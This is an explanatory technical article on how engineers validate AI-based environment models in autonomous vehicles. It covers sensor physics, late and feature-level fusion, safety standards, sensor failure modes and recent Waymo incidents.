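# Validating AI-based environment models in autonomous vehicles

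## What an environment model is and why it is hard to validate

An autonomous vehicle's software turns signals from its cameras, radar and lidar into a description of the surroundings, including the position and speed of nearby objects, the course of the lanes, and the ground that is free. Engineers call this description the environment model, though some authors write "world model". The software that plans the vehicle's path receives information about the street only through this model, so a mistake in it can directly affect steering and braking. *Dependable Environment Perception*, an overview by Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute that develops safety analysis methods for such systems, describes the model as the foundation for all decision-making in the vehicle.

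Validating an environment model means gathering evidence that a vehicle can use it to drive safely. Carmakers have decades of practice gathering safety evidence for brakes, airbags and engine controllers. Much of that practice does not transfer to environment models, because neural networks build much of the model, and engineers train these networks on examples instead of programming them rule by rule.

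### From sensor signal to braking

A delivery van stands at the kerb of a city street. A car approaches at 50 km/h, and a pedestrian steps out from behind the van, 15 metres ahead of the car.

The camera measures the brightness and colour of the light at each pixel. Its image can show a face, a coat or a pushchair, but it doesn't record distance, so software has to infer how far away the pedestrian is from size, perspective or a comparison of images. Radar transmits radio waves and receives their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to the object that reflected it, and the shift in its frequency gives the speed at which that object approaches or recedes. Lidar sends out short pulses of laser light and times their return (an echo from 15 metres takes 100 nanoseconds) to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. When the pedestrian first emerges from behind the van, with only a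 shoulder and a leg visible, that cloud may contain only a few points on the pedestrian. Each sensor performs poorly in some situations, which is a good reason to carry more than one kind.

Perception software then searches these data for objects, and sensor fusion combines the sensors' outputs, either as finished object lists or earlier, inside one network. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes the typical result as a list of objects, each representing one road user or other movable thing. The pedestrian's entry might contain the class "pedestrian", a position 15 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right of the car's path, a speed of 1.5 metres per second towards that path, and a degree of confidence.

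An environment model can also include forms other than an object list. An occupancy grid divides the ground into small cells and stores the probability that each one is occupied, without having to identify what occupies it. Lanes and free space are usually represented as curves and boundary lines that mark where the car may drive and where it physically can. A vehicle can use several of these forms together. In the van example, the object list contains only the van before the pedestrian appears, but a grid can also mark the cells behind the van as unobserved. A planner can use that information to slow the car before anyone comes into view.

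Planning software extrapolates the movement of each object, compares it with the car's own path and triggers the brakes if the two meet. Whether the car stops in time follows from a short formula:

stopping distance = v·t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the car's speed, t the time from the pedestrian's first appearance to the moment the brakes grip, and a the deceleration. Suppose t is 0.2 seconds, which is optimistic, and a is 8 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road. The car then covers about 2.8 metres before braking and 12 metres while braking, and stops just short of the pedestrian. If the pedestrian enters the environment model half a second later, the car travels another 7 metres at full speed and hits the pedestrian at about 37 km/h.

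### How the model can be wrong

A false negative is a real object that the environment model lacks. If the pedestrian is missing from the model, the car drives on because the planner has nothing to brake for. A late detection is a temporary false negative, and the half-second example above shows its effect. A false positive, or ghost object, is an object in the model that does not exist in reality.

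The model can also contain the right object with the wrong values. Suppose the car is still 25 metres away and the model gives the pedestrian's speed as 0.5 metres per second instead of 1.5. The planner calculates that the pedestrian will take 4 seconds to reach the car's path and that the car will have passed in 1.8. The pedestrian actually gets there in 1.3 seconds, before the car. A wrong class, such as "cyclist" for a pedestrian, can make the predicted movement wrong, because planners assume different movements for different kinds of road user. Hoss and colleagues group all of these errors into uncertainty about existence, state and class, but acknowledge that the line between existence and state is fuzzy. For example, if the model places a pedestrian three metres from the true position, an evaluator can score either one large position error or a false negative plus a ghost.

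How dangerous an error is depends on the driving situation. Missing a pedestrian who is walking away along the pavement does not change how the car should drive. Nor does missing a pedestrian at 80 metres but detecting them at 60, if the car is moving at city speed. Braking for a ghost is harmless on an empty road, but on a motorway with a lorry close behind it can cause a rear-end collision, and swerving around a ghost can take the car into a real vehicle. Hoss and colleagues report the objection that a false positive rate alone carries no safety information, because some ghosts matter a great deal and others not at all. Developers also cannot simply suppress one kind of error, because lowering the confidence at which the software accepts an object reduces false negatives but produces more ghosts.

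A single wrong attribute in an environment model can cause a driving error. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports preliminary findings by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) about a driverless Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas. The taxi stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, then prompted a remote operator to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The operator answered no, and the taxi drove past the bus. The software had presumably located the bus correctly, but the operator gave it the wrong value for the signals.

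### Reference truth

To identify errors in the model, an evaluator needs an independent record of what was really there, called reference truth or ground truth. A crash that resembles the scene with the van shows how hard that record is to get. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi without a safety driver struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that its technology "immediately detected" the child as she began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle, and that the taxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo added that, according to its own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary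 school* (2026) gives the same speeds, but they also come from Waymo, so the article adds no independent support.

Accounts differ even on where the child started. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, said that she ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB had video from the taxi and a school surveillance camera, and according to Land Line it found that she got out of the last of five queuing cars and crossed between that car and the one ahead. Its preliminary findings support the reported approach at 17 mph and the braking. As Land Line reports them, they include neither an impact speed nor a detection time, so Waymo remains the only source for the claim that the taxi detected her "immediately". To test that claim, an investigator would have to find when any part of the child first became visible from the taxi and compare it with the time stamp of her first entry in the environment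 model.

Hoss and colleagues adopt a definition under which a test needs a statement about the system, a metric that quantifies it, specified conditions, and a reference for the ideal result. For the van, the statement might be that the pedestrian enters the model within 0.2 seconds of becoming visible, in daylight on a dry street, as judged by a roadside camera. The claim "immediately detected" falls short of this definition because it has no number and no published reference.

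The roadside camera is also an observer. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) states in ISO 21448 that complete ground truth is available only in simulation. On a real road, what a vehicle or a human driver perceives is "an incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth". Anyone who scores an environment model on the road is therefore comparing it with another measurement, and has to show that this reference measurement is better.

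### Why testing the code is not enough

Engineers test conventional software by checking whether the program does what its programmers intended. For neural networks, Fraunhofer IKS points out that pure code tests check whether the programmers implemented the network correctly, but overlook that its behaviour stems from trained parameters and input data. Each layer of a network computes something like y = f(Wx + b), where x is the input, W and b are tables of numbers, and f is a simple fixed function. Programmers write this calculation, but training sets the numbers in W and b, often many millions of them, and those numbers determine whether the network classifies a patch of pixels beside a van as a pedestrian. A network trained only on sunny afternoons runs on the same code as one trained in all weathers, so both pass every test of that code. Counting how many lines the tests have exercised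 does not help, because a single image can run through nearly all of them.

Testing the network's behaviour instead, for example by showing it pedestrians behind vans and counting how many it finds, gives only limited evidence about situations outside the test. When a conventional speed limiter works at 49 and 51 km/h, an engineer can check in the code that nothing special happens at 50. Engineers cannot read a trained network this way, and it may find a pedestrian beside a grey van but miss the same pedestrian beside a white one or with an open umbrella. Fraunhofer IKS warns that after successful tests one cannot assume correct behaviour even in slightly different real situations. Testing every situation is infeasible because ten properties of a scene with five values each already give almost ten million combinations, without counting movement.

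One response is to demand robustness, which Fraunhofer IKS defines as the property that minor changes in the input produce only minor changes in the output, and to prove it mathematically. Experts disagree about how far such proofs can go. Fraunhofer IKS lists formal methods among its research topics. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report the view of a 2024 expert seminar that formal modelling of whole neural networks is unlikely to become feasible, though it has worked for path planning and could work for monitors around the network. Their reason is that safety requirements refer to pedestrians and vans, while a network processes pixels, and nobody has a systematic way to translate one into the other. For example, a person writing requirements would consider an umbrella a small change, even though it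 changes the pixels a lot. This is a judgement by practitioners rather than a proof of impossibility, but it fits a difficulty that Hoss and colleagues found in the literature, which is that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions captures what a pedestrian is. Engineers specify the concept through training examples instead, so they have no complete specification to check the system against.

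Fraunhofer IKS sums up the problem with the question "When is the artificial intelligence safe enough?" but offers no threshold. It describes work on measures of test coverage, quality measures that would satisfy a safety assessor, and training methods that take the specification into account from the start, since analysis after training is not enough. Troubitsyna and colleagues hold that safety is a property of the whole system, never of the learned component alone. For example, a detector that needs an extra half-second to detect the pedestrian may be tolerable in a shuttle at 15 km/h but causes the collision calculated above at 50 km/h.

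### Faults and performance limits

Two international standards cover different hazards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. For example, if a memory chip in the camera fails, the software may receive the same old image repeatedly and miss a pedestrian who steps out. Engineers can handle this fault by numbering the images and programming the car to stop if the number no longer changes. The first edition of the standard, published in 2011, expressly excluded nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing has broken. The second edition (ISO, 2018) dropped the sentence stating this exclusion but kept the focus on malfunctions.

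ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means freedom from unreasonable risk when every part works as built but the result is still not good enough. ISO gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that misidentifies a road sign on a motorway as a vehicle ahead and brakes. No component has failed, but the system has low accuracy in telling signs from vehicles, and some circumstance on that stretch of road turned this performance limit into hazardous behaviour. Such a circumstance is called a triggering condition, and much of ISO 21448 is a procedure for finding triggering conditions and judging how the system responds to them.

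ISO 21448 treats errors such as a network mistaking signs for vehicles separately from the faults covered by ISO 26262, although it acknowledges that they could be interpreted as design faults and covered by one standard. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is safe and deals with departures from it, so the remedies differ. Replacing a faulty chip restores a camera to its design. If a network misses half-hidden pedestrians, there is no sound design to restore, so the developers have to change the function or restrict its use.

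Restricting use means narrowing the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which the manufacturer has specified the system. These include roads, weather, light, time of day, and the vehicle's own speed and sensing range. Any claim about an environment model holds only within an ODD, so a detection rate measured on dry motorways is no evidence of performance on a school street in the rain. Blad reports that school districts in Atlanta and Austin asked Waymo to offer no rides during pick-up and drop-off hours (in the standards' terms, a smaller ODD) after its vehicles had repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. Participants in the 2024 seminar called the lack of specification and consistency in the industry's ODDs a critical issue. It also makes companies' safety figures hard to compare.

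### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. The entry *verification* in Electropedia, an international electrotechnical vocabulary, defines the term as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system fulfils its specified requirements. Validation concerns whether those requirements were the right ones. *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the customary questions "Are we building the system right?" for verification and "Are we building the right system?" for validation. For safety, FAME's *Safety validation* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, uses the ISO 26262 definition, which requires assurance both that the safety goals are adequate and that the system has achieved them.

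Suppose an environment model is required to contain every standing adult within 60 metres in daylight. A test team can verify this with a dummy on a closed track, and the system may pass every run. If it then misses a child who runs out from behind a van 15 metres away, with only her head visible above a bonnet, it has still met its requirement. The requirement was inadequate, and more runs with the dummy would not have revealed this. Such gaps are more likely with learned perception than with a brake controller, because nobody can describe in advance everything a pedestrian may look like. Hoss and colleagues note that many organisations therefore drive long distances on public roads to find situations that their requirements do not yet cover.

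## How camera, radar and lidar data are fused

In late fusion, each sensor's software produces its own list of objects, and a tracking program merges the lists. In feature-level fusion, one neural network merges intermediate data from several sensors before it reports any object. The choice determines which intermediate results an evaluator can inspect during validation. Both methods can create errors that no single sensor made.

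### Late fusion step by step

The tracking program, or tracker, keeps a record called a track for every object it has found. A track holds the object's estimated position and speed, with a variance for each that measures its uncertainty.

Sensors measure at different moments, and their software takes different amounts of time to find objects. If a camera's object list arrives 100 milliseconds after the exposure, a car approaching at 20 metres per second is 2 metres closer than the list shows. The tracker therefore moves every track to the list's time stamp, usually assuming that each object keeps its speed. It also increases the variances, since an object may have braked or turned in the meantime.

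The tracker then converts all positions into one coordinate system by rotating and shifting them according to where each sensor is mounted and which way it points. This step depends on good calibration, because an error of one degree in a sensor's assumed direction shifts the calculated position of a car 54 metres away by 0.9 metres sideways.

Next, the tracker decides which reported object belongs to which track, a step called association. For a single quantity such as distance, it calculates

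d = |z − x| / √(P + σ²)

Here z is the measured distance, x the track's predicted distance, P the variance of that prediction, and σ the measurement's standard deviation according to the sensor's software. A common rule, the three-sigma check, rejects a match if d exceeds 3. If several matches pass, the tracker typically picks the combination with the smallest total d.

The tracker can assign a radar echo to the wrong object. When a pedestrian steps out beside a parked van, the radar may receive one strong echo from the van's corner, at nearly the same distance as the pedestrian. If the tracker assigns this echo to the pedestrian's track, the echo pulls the pedestrian's estimated speed towards zero, and the planner predicts that the pedestrian will stay by the van. Fusion alone causes this error, since the radar measured the van correctly and the camera detected the pedestrian correctly.

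After a match, the tracker corrects the track with a Kalman update, a standard method for weighting a prediction against a measurement:

K = P / (P + σ²)

new x = x + K(z − x)

new P = (1 − K)P

The gain K lies between 0 and 1. When the stated σ is small, K is close to 1 and the estimate moves almost all the way to the new measurement.

Many trackers also calculate the probability that the object exists. Suppose a detector reports a real pedestrian in 90% of frames and a ghost at a given spot in 10%. Each detection then multiplies the odds of existence by 9, and each miss divides them by 9. From even odds, one detection gives a probability of 90% and two give 98.8%. If the planner reacts only above 95%, it has to wait for the second frame, and at ten frames per second and 50 km/h the car travels 1.4 metres in that time. (A simpler alternative is k-out-of-n voting, which accepts an object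 if at least k of n sensors report it.)

The tracker uses the same arithmetic to decide when to delete a track. Three misses in a row lower the pedestrian's probability from 98.8% to 10%, so a tracker that deletes tracks below 20% would remove a real person who walked behind a parked car for 0.3 seconds. A tracker that waits longer before deleting would keep that person but would also keep ghosts for longer. Developers can reduce the problem by counting a miss only when the sensor had a clear view of the spot. Multiplying the odds assumes that the misses are independent, which is doubtful, since an umbrella that hides a pedestrian in one frame will probably do so in the next.

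### Why the stated uncertainty decides the result

Suppose a car is really 54 metres ahead. The camera software gives a distance of 54 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The radar has picked up an echo that took a detour via a guardrail, and its software gives 60 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The standard way to combine two independent measurements weights each by the inverse of its variance:

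fused distance = (54/2² + 60/0.2²) / (1/2² + 1/0.2²) = 1513.5 / 25.25 ≈ 59.9 m

If the track starts from the camera's measurement, a Kalman update with a gain of 4/4.04, or 0.99, gives the same result. The fused estimate is wrong by 5.9 metres, but its calculated standard deviation is only 0.2 metres. If the planner relied on this estimate and braked at the last moment for a stationary car, at the 8 metres per second squared assumed earlier, the vehicle would hit the car at 35 km/h.

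The three-sigma check does not prevent this. The measurements differ by 6 metres and the standard deviation of their difference is √(4 + 0.04) = 2.01 metres, so d is 2.99, just under the limit. The check is weak because the camera is imprecise. With a camera standard deviation of 1.9 metres, d would be 3.14 and the tracker would reject the radar measurement, although it might then open a second track for a ghost car at 60 metres.

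Changing only the radar's stated standard deviation changes the outcome completely:

| Stated radar standard deviation | Fused distance | d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 59.9 m | 2.99 |
| 1 m | 58.8 m | 2.68 |
| 2 m | 57.0 m | 2.12 |
| 6 m | 54.6 m | 0.95 |

Adding sensors helps much less. Ten cameras that all measured 54 metres, each with a standard deviation of 2 metres, would lower the fused distance only to 59.5 metres, and a hundred would lower it to 57. The radar's stated uncertainty of 0.2 metres may accurately describe how precisely it times an echo, but it does not cover the possibility that the echo reached the sensor by an indirect path. An evaluator of late fusion therefore has to test the stated uncertainties as well as the measurements, by checking how often the true value falls within the stated range.

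*D3.3 Report on final AI algorithm development* (Aranjuelo, Arnautovic and colleagues, 2025), from the EU-funded AITHENA project, describes a Kalman tracker that makes such disagreements visible. The tracker, from the engineering company IDIADA, merges objects from cameras, radars and lidars. For every track, it squares the difference between each sensor's measurement and the prediction, divides the square by the expected variance, and adds up the results to form a conflict score. In the example above, the radar would contribute 36/4.04, or 8.9.

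The team tested the score with a radar and a Mobileye camera. When another car cut in at less than 35 metres, the score exceeded 1 in 3% of frames and never exceeded 2. When the test car followed another, it exceeded 1 in 39% of frames but never exceeded 4. The team attributes these moderate conflicts to changes in relative speed, which a constant-speed model predicts poorly. When a car ahead moved out of the lane, the score exceeded 4 in 24% of frames, especially beyond 80 metres, where the camera's uncertainty is larger. But the score is divided by the stated variance, so a correctly stated variance should have kept it low. This suggests that the stated variance was too small at long range or that the motion model was wrong there. The score cannot be used to tell which sensor was at fault, because it is calculated without ground truth.

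Another group in the project compared open-source programs that estimate distance from a single camera image. It found errors of around 10%, or 5.4 metres at a distance of 54 metres, which it thought might be too high for automotive use. The group therefore took the distance from the radar alone. This is sensible on average, but it leaves no second distance measurement to check against when a reflection causes a radar error.

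Late fusion is comparatively easy to test in parts. An evaluator can score each sensor's object list against reference truth, then feed the tracker recorded or synthetic lists and check its output. If a sensor drops out, the tracker can continue with the remaining lists, but it must detect the failure. If it treats the empty lists from a failed radar as missed detections, it will lower the existence probability of every object and may delete real ones.

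The main weakness of late fusion is that each sensor's software selects what to report without using the other sensors' data. In the van scene, if the camera and lidar detectors both discard their evidence of the half-hidden pedestrian as too weak, the tracker has no detection of the pedestrian to merge. Feature-level fusion can combine the weak evidence before any of it is discarded.

### BEVFusion and the shared grid

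Two research groups published designs called BEVFusion in May 2022. Both convert camera and lidar data into features on a bird's-eye-view (BEV) map, which shows the surroundings from above and is divided into square cells. A feature is a list of numbers that a network calculates for a patch of image or a region of space, and training determines what the numbers represent.

The lidar conversion is simple, because lidar points already have positions in space. A network calculates features for small volumes and flattens them along the vertical axis. Radar features can go onto the same grid. For camera features, the network has to estimate the distances first. In the design by Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFusion*, the network assigns each image feature a probability for each of 118 distances between 1 and 60 metres. It places a copy of the feature at every one of those distances along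 the line of sight, multiplied by the corresponding probability:

feature at distance s = p(s) × image feature

If the network gives a probability of 0.7 to a pedestrian being 15 metres away, most of the pedestrian's image feature goes into the right cell and the rest is spread over cells in front of and behind it. Six cameras produce about two million of these weighted feature points per frame, and the program adds up those in the same cell. An earlier method attached image features to individual lidar points, but it used less than 5% of the camera features with a typical 32-beam lidar.

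Liu and colleagues merge the sensors by stacking the camera and lidar features of each cell and applying convolutions, small filters that calculate a cell's new value from the cell and its neighbours. This lets them partly compensate when a wrong distance estimate has put the camera feature a cell or two away from the lidar feature. Other designs merge the sensors by attention. Each candidate object has a query vector q, each sensor feature has a key vector k, and the network turns the products q·k into weights that add up to 1. It then takes the weighted sum of the features, so a candidate can draw on features from distant cells or directly from an image.

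Output networks, called heads, take the merged grid as input. Liu and colleagues' detection head marks likely object centres and calculates size, direction and speed, while another head labels areas such as drivable road and pedestrian crossings. Occupancy heads predict whether each small volume of space is filled and assign it a class. All these outputs are part of the environment model, but the system doesn't produce separate lists of objects from the camera and lidar.

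Liu and colleagues tested the design on nuScenes, a public dataset of driving recordings. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many real objects a detector finds with how many of its reports are false. In a comparison with shortened training, the network scored 57.6 with lidar alone, 33.3 with cameras alone and 66.4 with both. In rain, the fused network scored 69.9 and a lidar-only detector scored 59.2. Because these scores are averages over thousands of objects, they don't show whether fusion misses some objects that one sensor alone would have found.

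The other *BEVFusion* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) addresses sensor failure. It reports that earlier networks used lidar points or lidar detections to select the relevant image features, so they could not use the camera without lidar data. Liang, Xie and colleagues instead built independent camera and lidar streams, and first trained and scored each with its own detection head. An evaluator can therefore test the streams separately. However, the group then trained the combined network for nine more epochs (passes through the training data), so the earlier scores are out of date for any stream whose weights changed in that time.

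Their results also show that lidar contributes far more than the cameras. The camera stream alone scored 22.7, the lidar stream 64.9 and the two together 67.9. When the group removed every camera except the front one, the score fell only to 65.1, about what lidar achieves alone. When it restricted the lidar to a 120-degree sector, the fused network scored 41.5, even after fine-tuning on such data, though this was still far better than the 21.0 of TransFusion, an earlier design that depends on lidar detections. Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection*, show scenes in which BEVFusion struggles to detect objects where lidar data are missing, while their own network detects them with the camera. Training a network mostly on data in which lidar gives the best answer does little to develop a camera stream that can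 work alone.

### Designs of 2025 and 2026

Later work tries to control how much each sensor influences the result. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *BEVDilation*, give lidar priority because its positions are more accurate. Their network uses image features to decide where to fill gaps in the lidar data and which lidar features to combine, but it takes an object's final position and size only from lidar features. This reduces the effect of misalignment between the sensors. When the group shifted the camera and lidar data relative to each other, BEVDilation's mAP fell from 73.0 to 70.4, while that of Liu and colleagues' BEVFusion fell from 68.5 to 61.2. However, BEVDilation depends more on lidar, and if the lidar fails, the image features have no lidar features to guide.

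Other designs partly return to separate detectors. The 2025 survey *All You Need for Object Detection* lists MV2DFusion among the methods with the best nuScenes results. MV2DFusion runs one detector on the images and another on the lidar points, turns their candidate objects into queries, and merges the queries by attention. An evaluator can score each set of candidates before the merger, much as in late fusion. However, the final step is still a trained network and has no stated variances to check.

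Aranjuelo and colleagues describe how to estimate what such a network uses from maps of its attention weights, which indicate how much each camera view and the lidar contributed to a detection. The maps are therefore a rough counterpart to the Kalman gain. To validate them, the team deleted the pixels and lidar points with the highest weights and measured how fast detection deteriorated. The team cautions that the maps may not fully convey how features interact inside the network.

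A detector can perform worse with a sensor that delivers useless data than without that sensor. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added a camera to two existing lidar-radar detectors and tested them on K-Radar, a dataset with rain, fog and heavy snow. In scenes where snow, rain or fog hid everything in the camera image, adding the camera lowered one detector's average precision for cars from 59.0 to 55.6 and the other's from 38.8 to 25.4. Liu and colleagues had attributed their gain in rain to the robustness of cameras in bad weather. The two findings can be consistent, because a camera can work well in rain until its view is blocked.

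Park and colleagues address this with a reliability value R between 0 and 1 for every position in the image. The network multiplies each camera feature by 0.2 + 0.8R, which reduces an unreliable feature to as little as a fifth of its strength. When the group trained the network to learn R only by improving detection, the first detector's overall score dropped from 78.6 to 76.4. The group then labelled whole images as clean, partly blocked or fully blocked, and trained the network to compare camera features with lidar-radar features at matching positions. This raised the score to 80.2, and allowing for small calibration errors in the comparison raised it to 82.0. With the camera fully blocked, the detector scored 59.0, the same as with no camera. R covers only the camera so far, so false radar readings caused by a reflection would still enter the grid at full strength.

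The group also froze the weights of the lidar-radar part while the rest trained, so evidence about those weights remains valid after the camera is added. The detection head did change, so an evaluator still has to test the complete detector again. *RAF* is part of a wider trend, and *SARFusion* (2026) also makes the routing of camera and lidar data depend on the scene. Aranjuelo and colleagues compared how fusion networks cope with corrupted data. They found that handling the sensors independently made networks more robust, as did hiding one sensor's data during training, while coupling the features deeply at an early stage made them less robust.

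More overlapping data does not guarantee a better detector. In *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Sattari and colleagues (2026) removed duplicate training labels for objects captured by two cameras. An image detector's score rose from 0.66 to 0.70 (out of 1) in one region of overlap and stayed level for several other camera pairs. The test used a nuScenes subset of only 404 frames, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

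Processing speed also matters. Liu and colleagues' network took 119 milliseconds per frame on a desktop graphics card, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.7 metres. Park and colleagues' more accurate version ran at 4.2 frames per second, so the car would travel 3.3 metres per frame. *FastBEVFusion* (2026) claims 50 frames per second, which would cut the distance to 0.3 metres. These figures come from different computers, so a developer has to measure the delay again in the vehicle.

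Even a correctly reported benchmark score can mislead if the test data overlap with the training data. *Camera and LiDAR BEV Fusion for Cooperative 3D Object Detection* (Shahbaz and Agarwal, 2026) describes a competition entry that fuses roadside camera images with lidar data from the roadside and a vehicle. The network scored 0.85 out of 1, but Shahbaz and Agarwal then noticed that 44 of the 50 test frames were also in the training and validation data released by the organisers. Since they had trained on both, the score mostly reflects frames the network had already processed. Training more heavily on those 44 frames raised the score to 0.89, and replacing the network's predictions for them with the published labels raised it to 0.99. Such overlap is a bigger problem for a fused network with few intermediate results to inspect, because evaluators must rely more on the final score than they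 would for a system they can also test part by part.

### Driving networks without an object list

An end-to-end driving network turns sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. Developers typically train it on recordings of human driving. It does not have to produce an explicit list of objects, so its planning layers can use details that a list would omit, such as a cyclist looking over one shoulder. Its environment model consists of internal features whose meaning nobody has specified.

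A network that never lists objects lacks the output that evaluators usually use to measure perception. The methods that Hoss and colleagues review compare an object list with reference truth at the interface between perception and planning. According to an NHTSA test framework they cite, assessment is much easier when testers examine perception outputs rather than only the resulting paths, because the outputs show, for example, at what range the system detects an obstacle. They also report that the voting draft of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires at least false negative and false positive rates as evidence of acceptable perception, but a network without an object list has no such rates to report.

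Developers can add a head that converts the internal features into an object list or an occupancy grid for inspection. An evaluator can score this output, but a correct list does not prove that the planning layers used the same information. The head might list a pedestrian beside a van while the planned path continues straight ahead. A network may also stop correctly for a pedestrian that its features do not represent, because it has learned to brake whenever the car in front brakes. It would then fail to stop for a pedestrian when no car is in front.

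An evaluator can distinguish these cases by changing one thing in the input and observing the path. If the evaluator removes the pedestrian from the camera, radar and lidar data and the path stays the same, the pedestrian did not cause the braking. The evaluator can test the loss of a sensor in the same way, but the scene must require a reaction, because on an empty road a network without lidar may follow the same path as one with it. The evaluator can then tell that the network fails, but cannot easily tell whether misalignment, over-reliance on one sensor or the planning itself was responsible.

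A developer can also run a conventional perception system alongside the network and block any path that leads into an object the conventional system has detected. Safety then depends on that system's object list, so the list needs the same validation as any other environment model.

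## How each sensor fails in particular situations

Sensor fusion can compensate for a weak sensor only if another sensor still delivers usable data. Evaluators therefore need to know which situations weaken each sensor, and especially which ones weaken several at once.

### Cameras

A camera pixel converts light into electric charge and can hold only a limited amount. When a car drives towards a low sun, the pixels around the sun fill up and all give the same maximum value, so a pedestrian in that part of the image is invisible. The lens also scatters sunlight over the rest of the image, which reduces contrast. Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 50 and the road behind it 100, a difference of 50%. If scattered light adds 400 to both, the values become 450 and 500, a difference of 10%. The detector's confidence may then fall below the threshold for reporting an object, leaving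 the pedestrian out of the environment model.

Camera images are noisier at night because fewer photons reach each pixel. The number of photons varies randomly by about the square root of its average, so a pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average has 1% noise, but one that collects 25 has 20%. That can exceed the difference in brightness between a dark coat and a dark road. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs moving objects. For example, a cyclist crossing at 5 metres per second moves 15 centimetres during a 30-millisecond exposure.

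Fog lowers contrast, because it weakens the light from an object and adds light of its own. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, simulate this with a standard formula:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

Here I is the brightness in the image, J the object's brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance, and β a measure of the fog's density. With β = 0.03 per metre, an object keeps 22% of its contrast at 50 metres and 5% at 100 metres. Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so in this fog it is 100 metres.

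Defogging images with software does not solve the problem. In simulated scenes, Panwar and colleagues found that detectors trained directly on foggy images outperformed detectors that received defogged ones. The similarity between a defogged image and the clear original was a poor predictor of whether defogging improved detection. The researchers labelled only vehicles, so the result may not hold for pedestrians.

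Dirt, raindrops and condensation block or blur part of a camera's view. At 30 metres, a smear that covers 5 degrees of the image hides a strip 2.6 metres wide, which is enough to cover a cyclist seen from the side. The smear moves with the car, so it can keep hiding the cyclist for as long as the cyclist stays in the same direction from the car.

A sharp, well-lit image can still lead to an error if the object looks unfamiliar. A network trained on upright lorries may not recognise one lying on its side, and the white wall of a trailer has few detectable edges against a bright sky. The camera records the object correctly in both cases, so checking image quality would not reveal the problem.

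*Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters, 2024) compared three camera detectors and three lidar detectors on pedestrians in the nuScenes dataset. The camera detectors found 52% to 57% of the pedestrians, and the lidar detectors found 63% to 85%. The camera detectors missed more pedestrians at long distances and when the pedestrians were partly hidden.

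The scoring rule probably explains some of the effect of distance, because a detection counted only if it lay within 2 metres of the pedestrian's true position. At 30 metres, the 10% distance error that the AITHENA project found for single-camera programs would put a correctly recognised pedestrian 3 metres from the true position. Kuznietsov and colleagues found little effect of weather, but the recordings came from Boston and Singapore, and much of the weather data came from the nearest weather station. The result does not rule out a strong effect of dense fog or snow.

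### Radar

Radar works in darkness and is much less sensitive to fog, but it measures direction poorly. Its angular resolution, the smallest angle at which it can separate two similar objects, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna, called the aperture. A 77 GHz radar has a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres. With an aperture of 10 centimetres, the resolution is

3.9 mm / 100 mm = 0.039 radians ≈ 2.2 degrees

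At 100 metres, this angle spans about 4 metres, more than the width of a typical lane. The echoes from a lorry and a motorcycle stopped beside it can therefore merge into one, and the environment model may contain only the lorry.

Radar can still separate two objects in nearly the same direction if they differ enough in distance or speed. The sensor used in *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues, 2021) had an angular resolution of 1.8 degrees, but it could distinguish distances 0.15 metres apart and speeds 0.087 metres per second apart. Differences in speed help radar separate objects in moving traffic, but help much less among stationary objects, which all approach the car at nearly the same speed.

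Radar software also filters out weak signals, typically keeping only those clearly stronger than their neighbours in distance, angle and speed. Kraus and colleagues explain that moving objects are more likely to pass this filter. A stopped car is harder to pick out because nearby kerbs, posts and walls return echoes with the same relative speed. Some developers of driver assistance systems have deliberately ignored all stationary echoes, because a radar that measures height poorly cannot distinguish a stopped car from a bridge or an overhead sign.

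A walking pedestrian can resemble a stationary object because radar directly measures only the speed towards or away from the sensor. In the van scene, the pedestrian walks at 1.5 metres per second, but almost at right angles to the radar beam, so their speed towards the radar is only 0.2 metres per second. This is little more than twice the smallest speed difference that Kraus and colleagues' sensor could resolve, so the radar may fail to separate the pedestrian from the parked van.

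Radar also produces ghosts. Surfaces that are smooth compared with the radar's 4-millimetre wavelength, such as house walls, parked cars and guard rails, act as mirrors. Suppose a pedestrian is 20 metres away in a direct line and 22 metres away by way of a wall. This one pedestrian can cause three ghosts. If the signal takes the detour in both directions, a ghost appears 22 metres away in the direction of the wall. If it takes the detour only on the way out, a ghost appears 21 metres away in the pedestrian's true direction. If it takes the detour only on the way back, the ghost is also 21 metres away, but in the direction of the wall.

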